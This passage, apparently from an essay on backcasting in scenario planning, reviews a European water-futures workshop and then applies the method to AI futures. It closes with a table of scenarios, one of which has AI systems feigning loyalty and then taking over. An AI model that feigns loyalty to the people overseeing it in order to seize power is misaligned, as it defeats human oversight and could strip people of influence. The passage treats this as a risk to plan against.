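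Of the 13 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 85% were satisfied with the forward scenarios but only 54% with the robust strategies, which some found too general. The forward scenarios and the backcasts also contradicted each other. Europe's main water law succeeded in parts of Europe in two of the forward scenarios but failed, at least at first, in all four backcasts. Kok and colleagues thought another workshop would be needed to resolve this. The contradiction might have gone unnoticed if the participants had worked in only one direction.

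The groups had also adjusted the goal to fit their scenarios. In Economy First, the goal became sustainable water as far as economic interests allowed, and in Fortress Europe, security came first. The strategies were therefore robust for four somewhat different goals.

### If the planners had feared the end state

Kok and colleagues considered only desirable goals, and the groups found 44 obstacles to sustainable water. For a feared outcome, the obstacles would be the most valuable part of the list, because they currently prevent it. A group working back from a Europe without enough water would want to identify and protect the obstacles to that outcome that exist in every scenario.

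Keeping only the pathways to disaster that appear in every scenario would also be dangerous. Suppose the four scenarios are equally likely. One pathway has a 1% chance in each, while another has a 20% chance in Fortress Europe and none elsewhere. Overall, the shared pathway has a 1% chance and the other has a 5% chance. A planner who kept only the shared pathway would miss the more likely disaster. Safeguards should work in as many scenarios as possible, but the search for dangers has to include those that appear in only one.

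Organisers would also have to stop participants from softening scenarios because they find them too gloomy. The water project's participants judged an early draft of what became Fortress Europe "overly negative" and rewrote it. In the final version, strong leadership resolves many of the conflicts and the European Union survives. The rewrite may have improved that scenario, but a similar change in an exercise about disasters could remove the disaster it was meant to study.

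The same approach could connect the two accounts of AI. The end state might be that most people permanently lose any influence over how they are governed. Analysts would then check, for each forward scenario, whether a given safeguard prevents that outcome.

| Forward scenario | How people could lose influence | Would AI that reliably obeys its developers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race and ignore warnings | AI systems pretend to be loyal, then take over | Yes, if the developers do not want a takeover |
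| A company slows down and makes its AI safe | The few people who direct the AI keep power for themselves | No |
| AI improves steadily and spreads everywhere | Companies and governments stop needing people | Not by itself |

Someone who considered only the race would probably put all their effort into making AI obedient. In the second scenario, that obedience gives a few people their power.
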